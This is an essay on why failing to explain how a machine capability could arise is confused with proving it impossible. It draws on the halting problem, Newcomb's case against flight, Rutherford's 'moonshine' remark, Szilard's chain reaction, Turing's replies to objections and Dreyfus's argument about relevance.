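# Why people confuse failing to explain how a capability could arise with showing it is impossible, in debates about machine intelligence

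## What the mistake is, and what showing impossibility requires

Machine intelligence is the ability of machines, now mostly computer programs, to do things that people do by thinking, such as proving theorems, translating a letter or planning a journey. Since engineers built the first electronic computers in the 1940s, people have disagreed about which of these things machines would one day do. Doubters have often argued that nobody can explain how a machine would do them. This deserves some weight, but it is a fact about what people know, and an impossibility, if there is one, would have to come from the machines themselves, mathematics or physics. People often conclude that machines have a limit because nobody can explain how they would exceed it, without noticing that this conclusion needs a further argument.

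### The inference and its hidden premises

Call anything that a system can reliably do a capability, and take some capability X that no machine yet has. The argument then runs:

1. Nobody can explain how a machine could do X.
2. Therefore there is no way for a machine to do X.
3. Therefore no machine will ever do X.

Line 2 follows from line 1 only if we assume that someone could explain the way if there were one. That assumption is reasonable when generations of competent people have searched a small field thoroughly. It is much less reasonable when the method might lie in an unexplored field, or when "nobody" means the speaker and a few colleagues. In *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1988) described how careful thinkers make this mistake. He suggested that Hobbes and Leibniz would never have wondered about the limits of a million tiny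 gears spinning millions of times a second. The idea contained no contradiction, but they had no way to take it seriously. Dennett thought that a "sense of silliness" holds philosophers back as much as any insight into logical necessity does.

Line 3 is safe if "no way" means no way at all. Usually, though, the speaker has considered only the methods known at the time, and line 3 then needs the further premise that nobody will find others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* cites an example of the same mistake given by the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill: some people reasoned that because women as a class had not equalled men so far, they never would.

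The argument also depends on the premise that people must explain a thing before they can make it, but they often make it first. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. So even if no one ever explained X, line 3 would not follow.

Logicians call the core of this mistake an argument from ignorance, in which someone concludes that a claim is false because nobody has shown it true, or true because nobody has shown it false. Lander University's *Argumentum ad Ignorantiam*, a teaching page on the fallacy, describes both forms. Both are invalid, and both appear in arguments about machines. Some people argue that no machine can do something because nobody has shown how one could, while others argue that it will happen because nobody has shown what would stop it.

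An argument from ignorance can be reasonable even though it is invalid. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, points out that it always fails as a deduction but may be quite good as a provisional judgement, provided that the evidence would have turned up if the claim were true. For example, a thorough police investigation that finds nothing is a reason to think the suspect innocent. Walton, in *Arguments from Ignorance*, calls it a common and legitimate type of argument. Lander University gives the example of a Soviet explorer who doubted the yeti because nobody had found a skull or a single bone, which is sensible, since large animals leave bones. In another of its examples, scientists reasonably concluded after testing that DNA would not crystallise, but they were wrong. A missing explanation is therefore weaker evidence that a capability is impossible if we would probably lack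 the explanation even if the capability were possible.

Hinton also sets apart John Locke's 1690 version of the argument, a debating tactic in which one side demands that the other either accept its proof or produce a better one. A sceptic who says "then tell me how it would work" and treats silence as a win is using Locke's tactic. Precaution is also different from belief. It is prudent to treat a gun as loaded if you do not know that it is empty, but Hinton argues, against Walton, that this gives no reason to believe it is loaded. Similarly, preparing for a machine capability does not amount to predicting it.

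### What "impossible" can mean

People use the one word for at least four claims, and the evidence for one may be worthless for another.

Some things are impossible in principle because logic, mathematics or physical law rules out every method. For example, no machine can correctly announce in advance what every other machine will do if one of the others receives the announcement and then does the opposite. A human forecaster would face the same limit.

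Other things are impossible for one method but may still be possible for another. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, each of which adds up its inputs with certain weights and passes the sum through a fixed function. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith 2026) states the relevant theorem for networks with one layer of such units between input and output. If the fixed function is a polynomial, there are continuous curves that no such network can match closely, however many units it has. (Adding up quadratics, for example, gives at most another quadratic.) Replacing the polynomial with any continuous function that isn't a polynomial removes this limit, and a large enough network can then come as close as one likes to any continuous curve over a bounded range.

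A task may also be possible in principle but infeasible with present resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives the example of the truth table, which tests whether a logical formula comes out true under every assignment of "true" and "false" to its variables. The method always works, but a formula with *n* variables needs 2ⁿ rows. For 300 variables, a program would have to fill in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Programs with cleverer methods can test many formulas with more than 300 variables.

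The weakest claim is that something is unlikely by a given date. A forecaster who gives a one-in-ten chance that some robot will be able to cook dinner in any stranger's kitchen by 2030 has taken no position on whether robots can ever do it.

People make this mistake when they have good evidence for one of these claims but assert another. For example, someone who calculates the size of the truth table and concludes that computers cannot check large formulas is treating a fact about one method as a limit on all methods.

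### What an impossibility proof contains

Some things can be proved impossible. Such a proof needs an exact task, a defined class of methods, and premises that hold for every method in the class, including those nobody has thought of. It therefore does not depend on anyone's failure to imagine a method.

The halting problem is the standard case from computing. The task is to answer correctly, in finite time, whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. The class of methods consists of Turing machines, the idealised step-by-step computers that Alan Turing described in 1936. Turing machines can compute anything that an ordinary digital computer can.

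Suppose a program H did the task. A programmer could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. If H returns "stops", D loops forever, and if H returns "runs forever", D stops. When D receives its own text, H's answer is about D itself, and D does the opposite. H is wrong about D whichever answer it returns, so no such H exists.

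The proof doesn't depend on how H works, so it rules out every way of writing H, including those that use techniques nobody has invented yet. Counting can also prove impossibility. All the programs for Turing machines can be put in a numbered list, but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that no such list can hold all the real numbers, so there must be real numbers that no program generates. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of impossibility theorems, traces all of them to mismatches in size between related objects.

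A sound impossibility proof rules out only the class of methods it covers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing's results imply only that a machine that solves the halting problem would not be a Turing machine. Christopher Langton, a pioneer of artificial life, went further and wrote that Turing had proved that nobody can specify such a machine. The encyclopedia also credits the problem to Martin Davis, probably in 1952, rather than to Turing. An imaginary computer that completed each step in half the time of the previous one would finish infinitely many steps in two units of time (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2) and could solve the problem. Nobody knows how to build one, and whether physics allows any machine of that kind is an open question. The theorem also doesn't prevent programs from determining whether a great many particular programs halt. Nor does it give people an advantage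 over computers, since nobody has a general method for the task either.

Perpetual motion is the physical counterpart. The task is to deliver useful work in repeated cycles without taking in any energy. The class is every physical device, and the premise is the conservation of energy. Over one cycle, the work *W* that a device delivers equals the energy *E* that it takes in, minus any increase Δ*U* in the energy stored inside it:

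*W* = *E* − Δ*U*

A complete cycle returns the device to its starting state, so Δ*U* is zero. If *E* is also zero, so is *W*. A patent examiner can therefore reject the machine without finding the fault in the inventor's drawing. The examiner can prove that the device fails without explaining why, and so is in a very different position from someone who only lacks an explanation of how a device could succeed. The exact wording of the task also matters, because a wheel that keeps turning without doing any work does not violate conservation of energy; friction is what stops it. Physicists established conservation of energy by experiment, so the proof is as secure as their evidence for it, which is very strong.

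In Mind Matters' *Is True Artificial Intelligence Possible?*, Eric Holloway rightly says that science can prove a negative, citing perpetual motion as an example. He then tries to prove that machine intelligence is impossible, using a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI. People solved about 85% of the puzzles, and the best program of the time solved 30%. He reasons that solving a puzzle means deriving a new principle, so one can treat the human solver as a "halting oracle", something that solves the halting problem, which no program can do.

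Holloway's argument fails on both the task and the class of methods. A halting oracle must be right about every program, but a test has a finite number of puzzles, and some program will always get them all right, if only by containing a list of the answers. The 30% was the score of programs that existed when Holloway wrote. Later systems built on language models (neural networks trained to predict text, often with further training by reward) scored far higher on the original ARC-AGI puzzles. Landgrebe and Smith, who believe that human-level machine intelligence is impossible, are more careful about test scores. They list serious flaws in the tests that developers use to show progress, but they don't count those flaws as evidence for their own thesis, because a faulty test cannot show that a capability is absent.

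### The argument from human brains

The best-known argument on the other side doesn't require an explanation of how intelligence arises. Human brains are physical and produce general intelligence, so at least one arrangement of matter can produce it, and no law of nature forbids it. This existence argument also shows why the inference from line 1 to line 2 is weak, since nobody concludes that brains can't produce intelligence just because we can't fully explain how they do it.

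The existence argument will persuade only people who think that a physical brain produces the mind. They include Landgrebe and Smith, who call their position a version of strict materialism. Yet they also hold that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, will never exist. These views are consistent because the existence argument leaves many questions unanswered.

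The example of the human brain leaves open how much generality is possible. Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk have described human brains as extremely general, able to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) disputes this because people with finite memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems and cannot perceive their own blind spots. This disagreement hardly matters to whether a machine could match people, since brains already show that human abilities are possible. But the brain is a doubtful precedent for a machine that could master every computable task.

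The argument needs a further premise to apply to digital computers, namely that a computer can simulate a brain. In Landgrebe and Smith's reconstruction, the usual reasoning is that the brain is a finite physical system governed by physical laws, and that a universal quantum computer can simulate any such system, according to a principle the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. They correctly reply that this principle is a conjecture. Turing never proposed it, and nothing he proved entails the premise, although several philosophers have written as if it did. John Searle, for example, thought it was "demonstrably" true that a computer can simulate a brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether a completed neuroscience will need functions that no Turing machine can compute. No experiment has yet found a physical process that needs such functions,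 so most people who rely on the premise think it is sound, but it remains unproven.

Landgrebe and Smith's next reply is that a simulation would require the governing equations and the initial quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the brain's surroundings, and that nobody can obtain these. As an objection to copying a brain particle by particle, this is decisive for now. But it concerns what people can measure, and a suitable program might exist whether or not anyone can measure a brain. Builders need not copy a particular brain in any case. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, includes among the possible routes to conscious machines an optimisation process that mirrors evolution, and evolution took no measurements. (Landgrebe and Smith have a separate argument against trained systems, which rests on the statistics of changing environments.)

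The existence argument gives no reason to think that people will find out how, let alone when. Landgrebe and Smith make a parallel point about the theorem on neural networks, which guarantees that a network with the right settings exists, but not that training on a finite amount of data will find them. Anyone who infers "engineers will do it" from "brains do it" makes a mistake similar to inferring that a capability is impossible because no one can explain how it would arise.

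Some critics object to the whole approach, arguing that the existence of one thing does not prove that a fundamentally different thing is possible. Spiders make silk, but that does not mean anyone can make silk out of sand. Brains are wet, grow, and run on chemistry, and computers share almost none of these traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes an argument as a faulty analogy when its two cases are too different to support the conclusion. Critics sometimes add that a computer cannot perfectly simulate even a double pendulum, two rods hinged end to end, because tiny errors grow until the simulated motion diverges from the real one.

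The objection succeeds against anyone who offers the brain as proof of what computers can do. But the claim of impossibility in principle still fails, because it was about all matter, including brains. The pendulum example is weaker than it looks, because two real double pendulums also diverge from each other, and both are still double pendulums. A machine with human capabilities would have to do the kinds of things people do, which is much less demanding than matching one person's brain state by state.

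People can also check, task by task, whether the difference in material matters. In 1945 Turing wrote that the computer he was designing would solve some of the problems that human clerks could solve, "working to fixed rules, and without understanding". Electronic machines took over that work, though their valves and wires had little in common with neurons. Each such success somewhat supports extending the argument from brains to computers, but it doesn't settle whether machines can do the remaining tasks. A defender who answers the critic with "then name the difference that matters" has returned to Locke's tactic.

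### Capability and understanding

Turing's phrase "without understanding" separates the question of whether a machine can do a thing from the question of whether it understands what it does, or experiences anything. Later disputes often lose this distinction. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) describes how, in 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom dropped any requirement that an intelligent machine work the way a human mind does, and asked only whether it could match or outdo what people achieve with their intelligence. AI research can have other reasonable aims, and the same paper cites Christopher Summerfield's case that studying human cognition will lead to more useful systems. If he is right, how a system works matters to the people building it, but that does not change what counts as having the capability.

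Consciousness is even less relevant to whether a machine could have a given capability. *Futures with Digital Minds* asked experts how likely it is that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle, and most favoured the view that they are. Even if most had doubted it, we could not have concluded anything about what computers can do.

Arguments go wrong when they use one word in two senses. For example, someone might argue that thinking requires consciousness and no machine is conscious, so no machine can think, and that since proving a theorem takes thinking, no machine will ever prove one. Here "thinking" first means a conscious experience and then means whatever process leads to a proof. To reach the conclusion, the speaker would have to show that only a conscious process can lead to a proof. Programs have been proving theorems since the 1950s, and mathematicians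 could check the proofs without deciding whether the programs were conscious.

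## Flight and nuclear energy, the precedents most often cited

People usually cite one of two examples of an expert wrongly calling something impossible. In October 1903 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that nobody could build a practical flying machine by known means, and eight weeks later the Wright brothers flew. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and nine years later a nuclear reactor was running in Chicago. Both men were wrong about something, but these short accounts leave out what each of them argued and why it failed.

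### Newcomb's case against the flying machine

Newcomb made his case in "Is the Airship Coming?", published in McClure's Magazine in September 1901, and again in "The Outlook for the Flying-Machine", published in the Independent. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) dates the second article to 22 October 1903. Newcomb later reprinted it, with passages from the first, in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*.

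His main argument concerned size. If a builder doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight goes up eight times (2³) but its wing area only four times (2²), so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice as much. Newcomb imagined an inventor whose machine fits in a watch-case and can carry one button. A copy twice as large, he reckoned, might carry two or three buttons. Suppose the original weighs a quarter of a button, so that its wings support 1¼ buttons in all. A copy *k* times as large can then carry

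load = 1¼*k*² − ¼*k*³

buttons. At double size this gives three, as Newcomb expected, but at five times the original size it gives zero, and no copy of any size could carry five buttons. Newcomb asked whether such a machine could ever be the right size to carry a person.

Newcomb added that this holds only for copies of one design. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a builder could combine many small machines instead of enlarging one, and Newcomb agreed that ten thousand of the watch-sized machines might lift a man. He then asked how anyone would apply their combined forces. At this point he was no longer proving anything, only saying that he did not see how to do it. He did the same with landing. Since only speed holds the machine up, he asked of the pilot, "How is he ever going to stop?" He thought that no inventor had yet put a workable answer on paper.

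Newcomb also considered the argument that flight must be possible because birds fly. He replied that a bird does not have to carry a 150-pound man as dead weight, and that a man is heavier than any flying bird. This reply is fair, and critics make a similar one to the argument from human brains, but it only removes a reason to expect success. Yet Newcomb called his demonstration that people could not fly using known materials, machines and forces "as complete as it is possible for the demonstration of any physical fact". He thought people would need something like a substance a hundred times as strong as steel, or a way to reverse gravity.

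The scaling law is correct, but Newcomb's use of it assumes that the large machine flies no faster than the small one. Lift grows with wing area and with the square of speed, so a machine with doubled dimensions can stay up if it flies about 41% faster (a factor of √2). Newcomb knew that speed could make up for a small wing, because he wrote in the same article that a plane ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet a second.

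The extra speed requires more power. For copies of one design, the power needed grows as *k*³·⁵, so a doubled machine needs about eleven times as much, and Newcomb expected a doubled engine to deliver less than eight times as much. This limits how far a builder can enlarge a design. Newcomb's conclusion also assumed that the limit comes before the machine can carry a person, which was false. To test that assumption, he needed to calculate how much power a known engine could deliver for its weight and how much drag a good wing produces. He calculated neither, and he considered only steam and electric power, although petrol engines were already driving cars.

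Many glider flights by Otto Lilienthal and others in the 1890s had already shown that wings could hold up a person. In the same month as Newcomb's first article, Wilbur Wright told engineers in Chicago about the gliders that he and his brother Orville had flown (*Some Aeronautical Experiments*, 1901). On 17 December 1903 the brothers flew a petrol-engined machine made of wood, cloth and wire. According to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*, the longest of that day's four flights lasted 59 seconds and covered over half a mile through the air. The machine's large, curved wings let it fly at that speed, roughly 45 feet a second, which was far slower than Newcomb had imagined. The pilot could touch down while moving and slide to a halt, so he didn't need to stop in the air.

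The Wrights had therefore used only known means, and Newcomb was wrong even about the limited class of methods he had chosen. In October 1908, when aeroplanes were flying in public, The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reported that he still did not share the general belief in great progress.

Wilbur Wright made a different mistake, misjudging when people would fly rather than whether they could. In a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, which Great Aviation Quotes reproduces, he admitted that in 1901, while working on the problem himself, he had told Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* includes a letter of May 1900 in which he describes himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man". He told the Paris audience that the shock had put him off prediction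 for good, though he also said that the future of aviation would be magnificent.

### Rutherford's moonshine

Rutherford had more reason than most to take the energy of atoms seriously. He proposed a theory in 1902 of how radioactive atoms disintegrate (Kragh, 2012, *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*). On 11 September 1933 he reviewed 25 years of such work for the British Association in Leicester. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature*, summarizes his account of firing streams of particles at atoms, followed by his warning that hopes of power from transmutation were "the merest moonshine".

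For particle beams he was right. Suppose that each particle costs energy *E* to accelerate, that a fraction *p* of the particles cause a nuclear reaction, and that each reaction releases energy *Q*. The energy returned for each unit spent is then

*pQ*/*E*

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium atoms with fast protons. *Lord Rutherford's Work*, a newspaper report on the experiments, put the energy released at a hundred times that of the bombarding particle. To break even, one proton in a hundred would have had to cause a reaction, but far fewer than one in a million did, because nuclei are tiny and repel protons, and because electrons in the target slow the protons down. The experimenters got back less than a ten-thousandth of the energy they put into the beam, and a better accelerator could not have prevented the losses inside the target. Backreaction's *Advent calendar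 23* (2011), a physics blog post, calls Rutherford's remark "perfectly reasonable" in context and compares the scheme to making antimatter at the CERN laboratory to fuel an engine.

Rutherford's remark became stronger as others repeated it. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, reported that experiments "had proved" hopes of releasing atomic energy to be moonshine, though no experiment had tested every way of releasing it. But Rutherford himself sometimes made claims that weren't limited to beams. An editors' note in Leo Szilard's memoirs quotes him as believing that we are "not likely ever" to control atomic energy to an extent that would be of commercial value. It is uncertain how firmly he held this view, since Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* says he feared that people might release the energy before they had learned to live in peace.

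Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, read about the speech in a newspaper. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that it set him thinking as he walked through London, and that an idea came to him as he crossed a street. If some element split when it absorbed one neutron and gave off two, a large enough mass of it could keep the reaction going by itself. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, carry no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them and electrons hardly slow them. More importantly, each reaction would supply the particles for the next, so the calculation for beams, which assumed that someone had to supply new particles each time, did not apply.

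If each neutron leads on average to *m* neutrons in the next round, one neutron becomes *mⁿ* after *n* rounds. With *m* = 2, twenty rounds give about a million neutrons, an example from an interview published by Web of Stories. The reaction dies out if *m* is below 1, which can happen because neutrons escape through the surface of the fuel. A larger lump of fuel loses a smaller share of its neutrons, because production grows with volume and escape only with surface area. In Newcomb's argument about flying machines, the same geometry made large size a disadvantage.

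Szilard had described a class of methods without knowing whether any of them would work. He first suspected beryllium because a wrong published value for the mass of helium made it look unstable, but it turned out to be stable. He applied for a patent in 1934 but could not interest other physicists. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work.

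That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium produced much lighter elements when they bombarded it with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the nucleus was splitting, the process now called fission. Szilard saw at once that the fragments would have too many neutrons for their charge and should shed some, which made uranium a candidate for a chain reaction. In March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected the extra neutrons in a single afternoon. A working reactor also needed a material that would slow the neutrons without absorbing too many, and graphite proved suitable. Enrico Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942, initially producing about half a watt. Herbert Anderson, who was on the team, credited Fermi with building the chain reaction and Szilard with inventing it eight years earlier.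 Commercial nuclear power followed in the 1950s.

### Fermi's ten per cent

People often add that Fermi was 90% sure in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The number seems to come from a conversation that Szilard described about twenty years later. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of a 2025 book about the dangers of AI, retells it. Szilard had asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to warn Fermi about the idea, and Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard went to ask him why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission releases neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent.

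When Fermi gave the figure of 10%, he was estimating whether fission in uranium would release spare neutrons, which nobody had yet measured. A chain reaction would have been impossible without them, so "90% sure it was impossible" is consistent with his estimate, but it makes him sound as if he had closed the question. He had thought of the possibility independently, had discussed it at a meeting in Washington and was preparing an experiment to test it. He was too pessimistic, but the fact that one event happened after he gave it a one-in-ten chance doesn't show that his forecast was unreasonable.

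Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. His objection was about precaution, and he could have made it while accepting Fermi's number. Szilard also remembered the disagreement as one about precaution. He and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

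### Clarke's two kinds of failure

In *Hazards of Prophecy* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke used both Newcomb and Rutherford to illustrate how predictions go wrong. He distinguished a "failure of nerve", in which someone has the relevant facts but refuses to accept where they lead, from a "failure of imagination", in which someone reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for vital ones still undiscovered. His clearest example of a failure of imagination is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that we could never know the chemical composition of the stars. Within decades, astronomers were determining it from starlight with the spectroscope.

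Newcomb's articles show that he never did the calculation that would have located the limit. That is a simpler fault than the failure of nerve Clarke attributed to him. The facts about gliding were available, and Newcomb did not lack imagination of the usual kind, since he devoted pages to the hope of controlling gravity. But Clarke's charge that he lacked courage is a guess about his character.

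Rutherford fits better as a failure of imagination, because nobody knew about fission in 1933. Clarke wrote that Rutherford had not considered a reaction that releases more energy than it takes to start, but Cockcroft and Walton's reactions already did that, counting only the particles that hit a nucleus. They lacked a way to set off further reactions, which Clarke does recognize when he compares fission to fire. Szilard thought of a chain reaction within days of Rutherford's speech, using the neutron, which Rutherford had praised in the same speech as a powerful research tool. So the general idea was within reach in 1933, although nobody yet knew which element would make it work.

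The two failures call for different remedies. A colleague with a table of engine weights could have found the gap in Newcomb's argument. No check could have revealed fission in 1933, and Rutherford could at best have limited his claim to the methods he had examined.

### Denials that held and promises that slipped

Clarke drew from such cases his law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong". His examples cannot support "very probably", because people remember these denials for having failed, and collections such as Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* include them for that reason. A list of ten failed denials doesn't show whether experts made twelve denials in all or twelve thousand. The story also appeals to people whose ideas experts have rejected. For example, *Historical Perspective*, which retells Newcomb's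 mistake, appears on a website named after a supposed perpetual-motion wheel.

Newcomb's own articles give a slightly fairer sample, because their other claims were not selected for being wrong. He was right that the explosions Congress had paid for would not bring rain to Texas. He was also right that no known material could make a working vacuum balloon, because air pressure would crush it, and nobody has flown one since. But he also thought it hardly conceivable that flying from Boston to New York would be quicker than taking the train. The sample is far too small to estimate an error rate, but it includes successes that the famous version of the story leaves out.

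The claim that chemists cannot turn one element into another has held up for much longer. Alchemists tried for centuries to make gold from cheaper metals, and by the nineteenth century chemists had concluded from these failures that chemical methods could not do it. They had no deeper explanation until physicists discovered the nucleus in 1911. Chemical reactions rearrange an atom's outer electrons, but an atom is gold because of the charge of its nucleus. As *Atomic Transmutation* explains, even stripping electrons from an atom changes it only temporarily. Chemical reactions typically involve a few electronvolts of energy per atom, while Cockcroft and Walton's apparatus gave each proton up to 700,000.

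This denial held because it covered only chemical methods. Transmutation itself was always possible. Radium transmutes on its own, though Lord Kelvin still found the evidence unsatisfactory in 1907. In 1919 Rutherford transmuted an element deliberately, turning nitrogen into oxygen with particles from a radioactive source. His warning about beams has also held, since nobody has obtained useful power that way.

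Confident predictions that a technology will arrive can also be wrong. Nuclear fusion, which joins light nuclei together, powers the Sun, and the first full-scale hydrogen bomb used it in 1952. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the president of the first Geneva conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. More than seventy years later, no fusion power station supplies a grid. In 2022 an American laboratory got about 3.15 megajoules from a fuel pellet that had received 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the grid. Physicists knew the mechanism and had the Sun as a working example, but they still got the date badly wrong. Fusion is famous partly because it is late, so it is not evidence of how often technologies miss their predicted dates.

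The cases of Newcomb and Rutherford refute the rule that if the leading experts cannot see how to do something, nobody ever will. One counterexample refutes a universal rule, however it was selected. But the cases don't show how often such experts are wrong, and they give no reason to think that a particular sceptic about AI is wrong. A critic who compares a sceptic to Newcomb still has to find the faulty premise in the sceptic's argument, such as an engine left out of the survey or a limit that nobody calculated. The cases also don't show how soon AGI will come, if it comes. The first reactor came nine years after Szilard's idea, but a forecaster who relies on that interval has to explain why AI should resemble fission more than fusion.

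## Turing's list of objections and Dreyfus's critique

Newcomb and Rutherford each argued about a definite kind of machine, but people who doubt machine intelligence often say only what no machine will ever do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied to nine objections, ranging from theology to Gödel's theorem in logic, and called claims of this kind, which he had heard often, "arguments from various disabilities". Fifteen years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave reasons to think machines had such a disability, and programmers could test some of his claims.

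### Turing on what machines will never do

In one of the objections Turing listed, the critic grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far but insists that nobody will ever make one do X. Turing's examples of X include being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new. He wrote that people usually gave no support for these claims, and suggested that they were generalizing from the machines they had seen. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, all of them ugly, each built for one narrow job and useless for a slightly different one, and unconsciously concludes that machines have to be like that.

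Turing replied that people who thought machines had these limits had seen too few kinds of machine. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He thought many of the supposed limits came from the small storage capacity of the machines people knew. Until shortly before he wrote, machines that could store even a thousand digits were very rare. He also recalled that a few years earlier, when few people had heard of digital computers, they were incredulous if someone listed the machines' properties without describing their construction, because they had no explanation of how a machine could have such properties.

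This is a guess about psychology, and it doesn't show that the claims are false, since people can reach a true belief through poor reasoning. So Turing also answered some of the claims about what machines cannot do directly. He thought that people who say machines cannot make mistakes are confusing two kinds of mistake. An idealised machine never breaks down, by definition, but it can still print a false sentence, and a machine that generalises from experience is bound to do so occasionally. A machine can also be the subject of its own operations, for example by helping to write its own programs. He gave no direct reply to the claims that machines cannot be kind, have a sense of humour or tell right from wrong.

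Turing also noticed that describing how a machine could do X often failed to satisfy critics who seemed to want an explanation. They thought the method was "really rather base" because it was mechanical, so they objected whether or not anyone could explain how a machine would do X. Turing suspected that their real objection was that machines are not conscious, which is a different question from what machines can do.

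### Lovelace's objection

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace described the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. If this is true of every machine, people must know how to do a thing before a machine can do it.

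Turing thought Lovelace had claimed less than that. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her evidence gave her no reason to credit the Engine with originality, but didn't rule out a machine that could learn. Turing added that the Engine itself might have been able to learn, because it was a universal computer. With enough storage and speed and a suitable program, it could imitate any other digital machine, including one that learned.

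Others had turned Lovelace's remark into the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him frequently, often because he had calculated carelessly. This is a weak reply on its own, since a careless person can be surprised by even a simple device. His better point was that people wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next one.

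Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) describes a surprise that didn't depend on carelessness. In 1956 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed some simple rules for finding proofs in geometry. Before anyone had written a program, researchers tried the rules by hand on the theorem that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. Pupils usually prove this by drawing an extra line down the middle, but the rules led to a proof without one. It compares a triangle ABC, in which AB = AC, with its own mirror image, ACB. AB equals AC, the angle at A equals itself, and AC equals AB, so the two triangles match and the angle at B equals the angle at C. Nobody involved had expected this proof, but Dreyfus later pointed out that historians credit it to Pappus, around AD 300. The example therefore shows that people can be surprised by the consequences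 of their own rules, but not that a machine can do something new.

Turing's fuller answer to Lovelace was that people could teach a machine. He guessed that a program able to play the imitation game would need about 10⁹ binary digits. In the game, an interrogator tries to tell a hidden person from a hidden machine by exchanging typed messages with both. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate would need fifty years (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹), if they discarded nothing. He proposed instead writing a much simpler program, like the mind of a child, and educating it with rewards, punishments and instructions. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was happening inside it. This removes the premise in Lovelace's objection, because a teacher can get a pupil to do something without knowing how to spell out the steps.

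But Turing had not shown that it would work. He had taught one such machine a few things, by a method he considered too unorthodox to count as a success. He admitted that he had no very convincing arguments "of a positive nature". He compared a fertile mind to an atomic pile large enough to sustain a chain reaction, and called this and a similar comparison "recitations tending to produce belief". His friend Robin Gandy said that Turing intended the paper more as propaganda than as a deep contribution to philosophy. Turing thought the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and trying the game. No program could play it well by then, so he was too optimistic about the date, but his replies to the objections did not depend on the date.

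### Dreyfus's argument about relevance

Dreyfus came to the subject through his brother Stuart, who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Dreyfus to evaluate its AI program, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon headed. Newell and Simon wrote explicit rules that a computer applied to symbols. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

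Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found early successes followed by stagnation in most of them. He saw that this alone proved nothing. He wrote that the difficulties did not show the task to be hopeless, and that only experiments could show how far faster machines and cleverer rules would get. He therefore looked for a reason why there had to be a limit. His argument runs roughly as follows:

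1. To act intelligently in everyday life, one has to pick out what is relevant.
2. Nobody can list in advance all the facts that might be relevant.
3. A digital computer can use only facts that someone has made explicit. It must either check every possibly relevant fact, and never finish, or ignore some and occasionally miss the one that matters.
4. A further rule for choosing the relevant facts doesn't help, because the computer then needs another rule for applying that one, and so on without end.
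5. People avoid this because they notice what matters without going through a list.
6. So digital computers cannot match people in everyday situations.

His example for the second and third steps was betting on a horse. A program might consider the horse's age, jockey and past results, and do fairly well. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. Dreyfus thought that people keep such possibilities at the edge of awareness, where they can affect a decision without being examined one by one. He found a similar difficulty in language, where a word's meaning depends on the words around it and their meanings depend on it in turn, so a program that must settle the other words before it can settle any one of them can never start.

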